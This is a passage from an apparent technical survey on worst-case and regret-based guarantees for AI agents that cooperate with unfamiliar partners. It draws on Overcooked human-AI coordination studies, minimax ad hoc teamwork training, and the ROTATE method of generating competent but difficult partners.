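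Under alpha, each user can secure only 0, because the other might flood the network. Any split of the 1/4 that leaves neither user with a loss is therefore stable. But if the first user has already sent 1/2, the second would lose 1 by flooding and nothing by sending nothing. A user who moves first can therefore expect the other to back down, and claims the full 1/4. The other user makes the same claim by the same reasoning, so no split can satisfy both. Gamma gives the same two claims, because it assigns each user their favourite equilibrium.

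Alpha is the right version for a coalition that needs to know what it can guarantee itself. But predicting whether the coalition will leave an agreement requires a realistic account of how outsiders would respond, and alpha may make leaving look much worse than it is.

A worst-case analysis can also rule out the least plausible behaviour. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* defines one version of the core in which a coalition considers only responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than before. Tennenholtz's *Rational Competitive Analysis* excludes the partner's dominated actions, those for which some other action is never worse for the partner and sometimes better. It applies this restriction to regret, but the restriction can also raise a guaranteed payoff. Suppose an agent in a first-price auction with whole-unit bids values the item at 80 and knows that no rival values it above 30. If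 rivals might bid anything, the agent cannot guarantee any gain. If they avoid dominated bids, they all bid less than 30, so the agent can guarantee a gain of 50 by bidding 30.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2023) proposes a solution concept between Nash equilibrium and maximin play. It assumes that opponents behave rationally with a specified probability and arbitrarily otherwise. The paper proves that a safe equilibrium exists in every finite game, whatever the probability. Computing one is PPAD-hard, as is computing a Nash equilibrium, and the agent still has to decide how likely its partners are to be rational.

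## Cooking in Overcooked with human partners

In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same payoff, so no partner has a reason to hurt the agent. As in the film example, the partner's good intentions do not improve the agent's guarantee. Shared payoffs also mean that a partner's mistakes hurt the agent. A cook whose partner blunders serves fewer meals, whereas a poker program never loses by its opponent's blunders.

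### A mistake in two kinds of game

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competition and cooperation with two small game trees. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then a human chooses left or right. In the competitive tree, the human wants to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent goes right and expects 3, because the human's best reply is to go left. If the human goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both want to maximize their shared payoff. The agent goes left and expects 8, which requires the human to go right. If the human goes left by mistake, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

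The 3 is guaranteed because the agent worked it out from the human's most damaging reply. The 8 is based on the human's most helpful reply, and that move guarantees only 1.

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has the same asymmetry. In a two-player zero-sum game, a copy wins by finding the agent's weaknesses, so training tends to expose them. Sound algorithms converge to an equilibrium policy and so gain its guarantee, although KataGo remained far from an equilibrium. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a common-payoff game, neither copy gains by trying something new once the two have settled on a way of working together. The agent then gets little practice with partners who work differently.

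*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that self-play can't ensure good results with people in cooperative games, even with infinite computing power. For example, if two copies of an agent had to invent a language, they would almost certainly not arrive at English. According to *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), self-play policies can still work with new agents in a game with more than two players if the game is close enough to a collection of separate two-player constant-sum games.

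### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each soup earns a shared reward of 20, and a game lasts 400 timesteps. The five kitchens pose different problems:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
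|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to travel around a ring without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | The cooks need to discover that they can pass onions over a counter |

Some agents trained in self-play, some in a population of three that trained together, and some with a model of human play. To build this model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained an imitation model on each half, then used one model as the agent's training partner and kept the other as a stand-in for an unfamiliar person.

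The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves and much worse with the held-out human model. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did better, but not as well as one trained with the held-out model itself.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In the Coordination Ring they usually relied on everyone circling in one direction, and kept colliding with a human who went the other way.

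The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as much as the better one in the other two. The effect was weaker than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people made up some of the difference by adapting to the self-play agents, which the human model couldn't do. In Cramped Room, people learned to keep off the route that the agent kept taking. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that people with an AI partner also adapted by tending to deliver the soups themselves instead of loading the pot, with no visible change in the total score.

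The 2019 result also depended on which games were included. The researchers removed 41 games in which participants did nothing, stopped early or were uncooperative, often by just watching the agent or getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the population agents remained significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

### Whether the agent needs data on people

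In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that an agent can learn to cooperate with people by training with varied artificial partners, although the earlier experiment had seemed to show that it must learn from human play. They trained 32 self-play agents and kept three versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to do well on average with all 96. In games with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than an agent trained with a human model, and participants preferred it.

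Training with less skilled versions of the partners was essential. The new agent and an untrained partner delivered 8.6 soups per game when the agent's training had included these versions, and 1.0 when it had included only fully trained ones.

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their result, that the human model helped only because its erratic play led the agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program, which can handle any situation, also did badly with the human model when it planned for an ideal partner.

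Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, give that explanation more support. They trained ten self-play agents for each of the same five kitchens and paired them with one another. They then repeated the training but began games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself. The table gives average rewards:

| Kitchen | With itself | With the other agents | With the others, after varied starts |
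|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the loss with unfamiliar partners disappeared, so it had come largely from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible plans. However, these partners were all trained with the same method, and people vary more. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents released with the 2019 paper and found that a person could stall them even in Cramped Room by leaving plates on several counters.

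Varied starts are not enough when cooks have to agree on what a signal means. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and wrong deliveries lose points. In one of them, self-play agents averaged 145 when paired with themselves and −81 when paired with other self-play agents. Varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −55.

### Recent studies with people

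Carroll and colleagues wanted to train a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which they thought might make self-play more viable. Jha and colleagues trained one using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. They tested the agent with 80 people in two kitchens it had not seen, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored higher than an agent trained in those two kitchens with Strouse and colleagues' method.

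Jha and colleagues' agent scored lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. But people rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that its readiness to adapt may reduce the score when the person is following a poor plan.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead searched for training partners that their agent handled badly. In games with 40 people, the agent scored 38% more than the previous best method in a kitchen with two possible soups. In Counter Circuit the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score.

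In the most recent of these studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They first trained several self-play agents across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with them and their less skilled earlier versions. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. In games with 73 people in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it earned the highest average reward of six methods, including those of Strouse and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues. The comparison left out E3T and Chaudhary and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show which approach works best with people.

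Zhang and colleagues found signs that their agent adjusts to a partner's skill. In one situation in the Coordination Ring, it tends to put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner is skilled enough to help fill it. With a weaker partner, it is more likely to walk to another pot that needs only one more onion, so that at least one soup gets cooked.

They also found that training in many settings is not always enough. In a simple foraging game, two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two places. With new partners and new locations, Jha and colleagues' method earned about half as much as the one that also trained with varied partners. Despite training in many settings, each agent had still formed its own habits about where to meet.

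### Why the worst case says so little here

All of these studies rank agents by their average reward with the human participants. Ranking them by their reward with the worst possible partner would be much less useful. Rohin Shah, one of Carroll's co-authors, gives the example of an even simpler meeting problem, in which two players have to say the same word, either "heads" or "tails". An agent could probably manage this with a person, but it cannot do so reliably with an arbitrary partner.

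Suppose two players each say "heads" or "tails", and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the agent says "heads" with probability $p$, a partner who always says the agent's less likely word limits its expected score to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The agent can therefore guarantee at most 1/2, which it gets by saying each word with equal probability.

| Agent's policy | Partner says "heads" | Partner says "tails" | With an independent copy | Guaranteed value |
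|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "heads" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads" 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| "Heads" half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ranking these three policies by guarantee reverses their ranking by self-play score. The policy with the best guarantee never does better than chance, even with a partner who always says "heads". If 80% of people say "heads", an agent that always says it will match them 80% of the time.

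Repeating the game doesn't improve the guarantee, because a partner who chooses at random in every round limits any agent to an average of 1/2. Shah concludes more generally that the more kinds of partner an agent has to be robust to, the less it can coordinate with them.

In Overcooked, an agent's worst-case guarantee can fall to zero. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so a partner can keep the score at zero by standing still. In some other layouts, a partner can block the agent by standing on the only square from which it can reach the serving counter. When the guarantee is zero, ranking by it places an excellent cook level with one that never moves.

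Excluding partners who block the way raises the guarantee in most kitchens, but the guarantee then mainly measures how well the agent cooks alone. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone in Cramped Room could earn roughly 220 points, or 11 soups, over about 1,200 timesteps. An agent might match that score with an idle partner and still be bad at sharing the work.

Chaudhary and colleagues ran into the same problem in training. An adversary rewarded for lowering the team's score has a reason to sabotage the cooking, so they let it choose only among partners produced by a model of cooperative play. It still mostly chose partners that achieved little, including one that stood in a corner. The agent did better when the adversary instead looked for partners that scored much higher with a copy of themselves than with the agent. An idle partner scores nothing with a copy of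 itself either, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

That gap only roughly approximates regret, because a partner's own copy may not be its best teammate. *PopGen* (2026) includes a simulated partner that plates and serves soup but never fetches an onion. Two copies of it would earn nothing, so the gap would not reveal an agent that fails with it. Yet this partner is easy to help, since the agent only has to supply the onions. The study's self-play agents never put an onion in the pot with this partner, while the paper's own agent put in about five per game.

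A designer who wants a useful worst-case guarantee therefore has to narrow the set of partners, for example to a fixed population or to partners that are competent with at least one teammate.

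## Training on the worst mix of known partners

An agent with a fixed population of training partners can train with some of them more often than others. Strouse and colleagues trained their cook to do well on average with 96 artificial partners, which treats all of them as equally likely. An agent trained that way may neglect a difficult partner, because practice with easier ones can raise the average faster. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) instead let an adversary decide how often the agent trains with each partner in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, where ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with teammates met for the first time. The adversary keeps moving training time towards the partners with whom the agent currently does worst.

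### Scenarios and their scores

Villin and colleagues call each line-up of players a scenario. In a game with $m$ seats, copies of the agent fill $c$ of them, where $c$ is between 1 and $m$, and policies from a fixed background population fill the other $m - c$. The scenario with $c = m$ is self-play, in which the agent meets only copies of itself. A two-seat game with nine background policies has ten scenarios, one for each background policy plus self-play.

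The agent's score in a scenario, $U(\pi, \sigma)$, is the expected total payoff per copy of the agent. What the background players earn doesn't count. For a set $\Sigma$ of scenarios, Villin and colleagues then compute three summary scores:

$$U_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\Sigma|} \sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma} U(\pi, \sigma)$$

$$U_{\min}(\pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} U(\pi, \sigma)$$

$$R_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \left( U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi, \sigma) \right)$$

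Here $U^*(\sigma)$ is the best score any policy achieves in scenario $\sigma$. Worst-case utility, $U_{\min}$, is the guaranteed value when the partner set is narrowed to $\Sigma$. Villin and colleagues recommend it when a score below some threshold is unacceptable, as with a surgical robot that must work with unfamiliar surgeons. Worst-case regret, $R_{\max}$, suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid scoring much lower than was possible.

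### The adversary's prior

The learner picks a policy $\pi$ and the adversary picks a prior $\beta$ over the scenarios. The learner's payoff is its average score under that prior, $U(\pi, \beta) = \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma) U(\pi, \sigma)$, which the adversary tries to minimise. For any fixed policy, the adversary can do this by putting all its weight on the worst scenario. A learner that maximises its payoff against this adversary therefore maximises $U_{\min}$.

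The idea comes from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), in which a single agent faces an unknown environment and an adversary chooses the prior over environments. They show that this game has a value when the number of possible environments is finite. A randomized policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at the start of play. The score is therefore linear in both the probabilities of that draw and the adversary's prior, so the minimax theorem applies. Villin and colleagues extend the proof to unknown partners.

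The proof works when the agent fills one seat, but copies that randomise independently break the linearity. In the heads-or-tails game, for instance, always saying either word scores 1 with a copy, but an even mix of the two scores only 1/2. Adding self-play to the scenarios can then open a gap between maximin and minmax. Suppose two players each choose A or B once, with these payoffs to the agent:

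| | Other player A | Other player B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |

If the scenarios are self-play and a partner who chooses at random, the agent can guarantee 1.75 by also choosing at random. But the agent can earn at least 1.8 in response to any prior the adversary announces. The guarantee of 1.75 still holds, but the adversary's prior no longer proves that it is the best one available.

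Even when the game has a value, and the maximin policy is therefore a best response to the worst prior, other best responses may guarantee less. In the A/B game from the first section, the worst prior is an even chance of X and Y. Always playing A is a best response to that prior, but its guaranteed value is 0. A designer who finds the worst prior and keeps it fixed during training could therefore end up with a policy whose guaranteed value is also 0.

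The adversary can also ruin training by concentrating on a hopeless partner, with whom the agent scores zero whatever it does. This is an extreme form of the sabotage problem that Chaudhary and colleagues encountered. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by having the adversary maximise regret, which is zero in a hopeless scenario. However, this requires finding $U^*(\sigma)$ for every scenario, usually by training a separate best response.

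To keep using utility, Villin and colleagues assume that in every scenario at least two policies get different scores. They consider this realistic for cooperative tasks, but the condition is weak. It holds even for a partner with whom the agent can score only between 0 and 1. If the agent can score between 50 and 100 with every other partner, the adversary will still assign nearly all the training to the low-scoring partner.

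### Gradient descent-ascent

The algorithm adjusts the policy and the prior together:

1. Start with a random policy and equal weight on every scenario.
2. Find the current policy's score in each scenario, by exact calculation or by playing games.
3. Subtract a small multiple of each score from that scenario's weight, then shift the weights back to the nearest valid probabilities.
4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that most improves its average score under the prior.
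5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then return a policy and prior from a randomly chosen step of the run.

Suppose two scenarios have equal weight, the agent scores 10 in one and 4 in the other, and the multiple is 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 times each score gives weights of 0.30 and 0.42. These add up to 0.72, so each gets another 0.14 to bring the total to 1, and the new weights are 0.44 and 0.56. The regret version adds a multiple of each scenario's regret instead.

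When the agent fills several seats, slightly older versions of its policy play the other copies, so that the learner's partners don't change as it learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved a convergence result for this kind of algorithm, but it covers only scenarios in which the agent fills one seat. It also assumes that the policy has a separate set of adjustable action probabilities for every history. The result guarantees only that the algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to the policy stop helping, which may not be the best policy overall.

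An earlier method chose partners by a fixed rule instead of using an adversary. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) proposes making a partner's chance of selection inversely proportional to the agent's score with it. In practice, the method uses the rank of each score instead of the score itself, for stability. In Overcooked, agents trained this way did better with a model of human play than agents trained with uniformly chosen partners.

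The inverse-score rule can miss the maximin policy, as the example with two network links shows. Suppose one known partner always takes the fast link and the other always takes the slow one. An agent that always takes the fast link scores 3 with the first partner and 6 with the second, so the rule gives it the first partner two thirds of the time. The fast link still averages 4 against that mix, compared with 3.33 for the slow link, so the agent keeps taking it and guarantees only 3. An adversary would raise the first partner's share to 80%, where the two links score the same. The maximin policy takes the fast link 40% of the time and guarantees 3.6.

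### A three-round prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested their method on a game small enough for exact calculation. Two players play three rounds. In each round, both get 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player can therefore earn at most 15 over the game.

The nine known partners include one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that acts at random. Two play tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection, and two do the opposite of what the agent did last. Of the remaining two, one cooperates until the agent defects, and the other defects until the agent cooperates. For the test, Villin and colleagues generated 512 new partners, each of which behaves similarly to one of the nine.

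They compared the two adversarial methods with self-play, fictitious play (in which the agent trains with randomly chosen past versions of itself), and training on a uniform prior. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Method | Average, known | Worst, known | Regret, known | Average, new | Worst, new | Regret, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | **3.00** | 9.00 | **8.34** | **3.00** | 9.00 |
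| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | **3.79** | 7.96 | 2.78 | **4.35** |
| Uniform prior | **8.54** | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random play | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the known partners, the method that does best on each score is the one that aims at it. Uniform training produced a policy close to cooperating until the partner defects. Against a partner who always defects, that policy gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other two, so its worst case is 2. Compared with uniform training, minimax regret lowers the average by 0.31, raises the worst case by 0.26 and lowers the worst regret by 1.18. Self-play and fictitious play do worse than random play on all three scores.

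The maximin policy's guarantee of 3.00 is no better than what an agent could get without knowing its possible partners. An agent that always defects earns at least 1 per round with any partner, so it is also guaranteed 3. Narrowing the partner set to nine known policies did not raise the guarantee, because one of the nine always defects and no policy can earn more than 3 from that partner.

The maximin policy also had the best average with the new partners. Those partners are noisier than the known ones, which probably favours defection. Defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating within a round, and the agent has less to lose by it when the partner's later behaviour depends less on what the agent did.

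How well low regret with known partners carries over to new ones depends on who the new partners are. An earlier workshop version of the study, *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used only four known partners, and its 32 new partners were random policies that did not have to resemble the known ones. The minimax regret policy had a worst regret of 2.11 with the known partners and 8.45 with the new ones. Random play had a worst regret of 4.5 with the new partners, the lowest of any method. The maximin policy again had the best average with new partners.

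### Why the maximin policy never learns to answer a cooperator

During maximin training, the adversary moves its weight to the partner who always defects. The agent then sees only histories in which its partner has defected, and it learns to defect in reply. Its action probabilities after a partner cooperates no longer affect its score, so training leaves them unchanged. Villin and colleagues found that the finished policy had no settled response to a partner who cooperates.

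This doesn't lower worst-case utility, so the algorithm doesn't correct it. The maximin criterion treats two policies that both guarantee a utility of 3 as equally good, even if one earns much more with friendlier partners.

A policy that keeps the guarantee of 3 can't improve the worst-case regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could improve both the regret and the overall performance. To earn 3 from a partner who always defects, the agent has to defect in the first round and keep defecting for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such an agent defect throughout and get 3 each, whereas two cooperating copies would get 12 each, so every policy with a guarantee of 3 has a regret of 9 in self-play. Any improvement in overall performance has to come from its results with other partners.

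The underlying problem remains when the adversary maximises regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an agent learning to solve mazes. Two T-shaped mazes look the same to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. It can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1. The reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so the regret there stays below 1 however badly the agent does. The adversary therefore keeps presenting the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

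Beukman and colleagues train in stages instead. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, they fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the mazes the adversary chose. The agent then trains on the remaining mazes, where it can change its behaviour only in other situations, and the process repeats. They prove that each stage keeps the original guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the mazes still to be covered. In the dilemma, a similar procedure could fix the agent's defections against a defector and then train its replies to partners who cooperated in the first round.

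### Cooking with known and new partners

The second experiment used a version of Overcooked from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and each delivery of tomato soup again earns 20. Villin and colleagues trained ten background cooks as the known partners and another ten for testing. The cooks in each set learned in small separate groups and differed in how much they valued the other cook's reward and how much they disliked losses. Both sets came from the same procedure with different random seeds, so the test cooks were new but of the same kind as the known partners.

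Each method could use up to 40 million steps of play and had three training runs. The table combines results from two kitchens and gives the standard error over the runs.

| Method | Average, known | Worst, known | Regret, known | Average, new | Worst, new | Regret, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 266.0 ± 7.9 | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 266.4 ± 10.1 |
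| Minimax regret | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 230.7 ± 28.2 | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 248.2 ± 28.4 |
| Uniform prior | 209.7 ± 23.9 | 96.8 ± 13.4 | 357.6 ± 16.1 | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
| Fictitious play | 129.9 ± 13.9 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 483.5 ± 16.1 | 152.2 ± 16.8 | 16.7 ± 11.7 | 369.7 ± 19.7 |
| Self-play | 124.8 ± 26.4 | 15.7 ± 10.5 | 460.8 ± 21.7 | 117.4 ± 12.5 | 6.7 ± 3.5 | 367.5 ± 11.6 |

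With its worst known partner, the maximin agent scored more than twice as much as the agent trained on a uniform prior. With the worst new partner, it scored 66.0 and the uniform-prior agent scored 33.6, or roughly three soups compared with fewer than two. The maximin agent's 66.0 is still a steep fall from 225.3. The results don't show which of the two adversarial methods does better with the worst new partner, since the minimax regret agent's standard error alone is 16.

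Villin and colleagues also tested the agents with Melting Pot's own background players, which were much easier to work with. The maximin agent's worst score with these players was 224.9, and the uniformly trained agent's was 106.3.

The most surprising result is that the maximin agent averaged 266.9 with known partners, while the uniformly trained agent averaged 209.7. Uniform training directly maximizes this average, so with enough training no other method should beat it. It must have stopped well short of the best average it could reach. In one of the two kitchens, the uniformly trained agent scored close to zero with at least one partner.

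Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing prior works like a curriculum. It keeps pairing the agent with partners it hasn't mastered, so the agent tries behaviour it would otherwise have missed and learns faster. If so, much of the gain in the table comes from better training, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much a guarantee would lower the average score of fully trained agents. The dilemma gives a cleaner estimate because the calculations were exact. The maximin policy averaged 0.85 less than the uniformly trained one with the known partners.

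*JaxAHT* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that concentrating on difficult partners generally improves the average score. It compared methods of ad hoc teamwork after trying up to 140 settings for each method on each task, and no method was best on every task. Strouse and colleagues' method, which doesn't favour difficult partners, was among the three strongest, while COLE, which gives more training time to the partners an agent works worst with, was often the weakest. The study attributes COLE's results to a lack of variety among its partners. It didn't test Villin and colleagues' algorithm, and it ranked methods by average score, so it isn't evidence about their worst-case results.

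*JaxAHT* helps explain why the minimax regret agent did less well than the maximin agent. To calculate regret, Villin and colleagues estimated the best possible score with each partner by training a separate agent with that partner for 10 million steps. They suspect that these estimates were too rough. In the *JaxAHT* study, agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored the supposed best response to a particular partner, probably because some partners are hard to learn from in isolation. If the estimated best score is too low, the calculated regret is also too low, and the adversary pairs the agent with that partner too rarely.

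### New partners close to the known ones

The guarantees so far cover only the partners in the training population. Villin and colleagues extend them to strangers who behave almost like one of those partners. They define the distance between two partners as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities of each action, in the situation where that sum is largest. For example, a stranger at a distance of 0.5 from a partner who always defects may cooperate up to a quarter of the time. If there are several partners, their differences are added together.

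Suppose that every new scenario lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of a known one with the same number of copies of the agent. Let the game last $T$ rounds, with a payoff between 0 and $r$ in each. Then the maximin policy's worst score with the new partners satisfies

$$U_{\min}^{\text{new}} > U_{\min}^{\text{known}} - \frac{\varepsilon T^2 r}{2}$$

The slack grows with the square of the number of rounds because a longer game gives the partner more chances to act differently, and each difference can affect every round that follows. For the minimax regret policy, the slack is twice as large because both the best achievable score and the agent's own score may shift.

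Villin and colleagues' dilemma used strangers at a distance of up to 0.5, with three rounds and a top payoff of 5. The slack is $0.5 \times 9 \times 5 / 2 = 11.25$, on a scale that runs from 0 to 15. Subtracting it from the guarantee of 3 gives a negative bound, which is uninformative because no policy can score below 0. A more careful calculation for this game also gives a negative bound. The stranger acts like its known counterpart with probability at least 3/4 in each round, so the chance that the two have diverged is at most 25% by the first round, 44% by the second and 58% by the third. Multiplying the sum of these probabilities by the top payoff of 5 gives a slack of about 6.3, more than twice the guarantee.

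The measured worst score nevertheless stayed at 3.00 because the maximin policy's worst scenario is self-play, which has no background partner and so is the same in both tests. This is unrelated to the bound. Villin and colleagues also varied the distance, in a single run. The uniformly trained policy lost the most as the strangers became less familiar, and the minimax regret policy's worst regret rose only slightly.

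In longer games, the bound is useful only if strangers are almost identical to known partners. In a 400-step cooking game that pays at most 20 per step, a stranger must be within about 1/80,000 of a known partner to keep the slack to one soup. The new cooks were certainly further away than that, so their results are evidence about how the method performs, not about the theorem. Zhao and colleagues had earlier derived a similar lower bound for human partners, which holds if some agent in the training population behaves almost like the human.

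No comparable guarantee holds for the average. Villin and colleagues point out that the new partners might all resemble the agent's worst known partner, in which case the agent's average with them could be as low as its worst case. A population of near-constant defectors would have this effect in the dilemma. In the kitchens, the maximin agent's average with the new cooks was even lower than its score with its worst known partner (195.7 against 225.3), because the new cooks weren't close enough to the known ones for the bound to matter.

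An adversary can only reweight the partners in the training population, so the guarantee for unfamiliar partners depends heavily on how well that population covers them. *PopGen*, which generates new partners, found that larger populations in Overcooked were more varied and raised the agent's score with its worst unfamiliar partner. Agents trained by self-play or by Strouse and colleagues' method scored zero with their worst unfamiliar partners.

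## Searching for the hardest partner that is still competent

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed population of training partners with a generator that trains new ones. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked KataGo.) In each cycle, the generator trains a partner to expose the agent's current weaknesses, and the agent then trains with that partner and all the earlier ones. The cycle repeats 20 or 30 times.

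If the generator could produce any partner at all, it might produce a cook that stands still. Wang and colleagues therefore look for competent partners with whom the agent has high regret.

### Competent partners

Write $\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)$ for the best response to a partner $\sigma$, and $U$ for the return the team shares. The agent's cooperative regret is

$$R(\pi, \sigma) = U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma), \sigma) - U(\pi, \sigma)$$

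A partner is competent if it reaches a return of at least $K$ with its best response. The partner set $\Sigma_K$ contains every such partner, and the agent's task is to find

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma_K} R(\pi, \sigma)$$

This definition of competence is broad enough that it can include the cook in *PopGen* that never fetches an onion, since a good partner can fetch the onions. In Forced Coordination, any floor above zero excludes a cook that never moves.

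Regret alone would not exclude poor partners. In an example from Wang and colleagues, partner action X gives a reward of 5 whatever the agent does, while Y gives 1 if the agent plays A and 0 if it plays B. The agent has no regret with X, so a partner that maximises regret plays Y, which is worse for both. A floor of 2 rules out a partner that always plays Y.

The floor also turns a limit on regret into a guaranteed return. If the agent's regret is at most $r$ with every competent partner, it earns at least $K - r$ with each of them, because the best response to each earns at least $K$. For example, a floor of 75 and a worst-case regret of 20 guarantee a return of at least 55.

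Zero regret with every competent partner may be unattainable. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they grab different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. As in the heads-or-tails game, the agent does best by choosing at random, which leaves a worst-case regret of 1/2 if success is worth 1. If the task lasted many rounds, the agent could tell after one round which partner it had and would have no further regret. The agent in *ROTATE* can adapt this way because its actions depend on what has happened so far.

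### A weight that enforces the floor

The generator doesn't check each partner against $K$. Instead, it adds a reward for competence, with weight $\lambda$, and trains the partner to maximise

$$R(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda\, U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma), \sigma)$$

Let $U_{\max}$ be the highest return any partner reaches with its best response, and $U_{\min}$ the lowest return any partner can inflict on the current agent. Wang and colleagues prove that every partner that maximises the objective satisfies

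$$U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma), \sigma) \ge \frac{\lambda U_{\max} + U_{\min}}{\lambda + 1}$$

A floor of $K$ therefore holds whenever

$$\lambda \ge \frac{K - U_{\min}}{U_{\max} - K}$$

Suppose the best team return is 100 and the worst is 0. A floor of 75 needs a weight of $75/25 = 3$. A partner that reaches 100 with its best response scores at least $3 \times 100 = 300$, since regret is never negative. A partner that reaches only $s$ has a regret of at most $s$, so it scores at most $s + 3s = 4s$ and needs an $s$ of at least 75 to reach 300. The required weight rises quickly with the floor, to 9 for a floor of 90 and 99 for a floor of 99.

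The weight keeps partners above the competence floor, but the generator may still miss the hardest partner above it. Suppose one partner earns 80 with its best response and 0 with the agent, while another earns 100 and 30. With a weight of 3 on the best-response return, the first scores $80 + 3 \times 80 = 320$ and the second scores $70 + 3 \times 100 = 370$. The generator selects the second, although the first is also competent and causes more regret.

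### Sabotage

The floor has a bigger loophole. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a corridor kitchen one person wide. The robot cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it stops for the rest of the game and blocks the corridor. The robot counts as competent because a partner playing the best response to it keeps its distance. An agent that doesn't know to do this will soon come too close and cause the robot to block the corridor.

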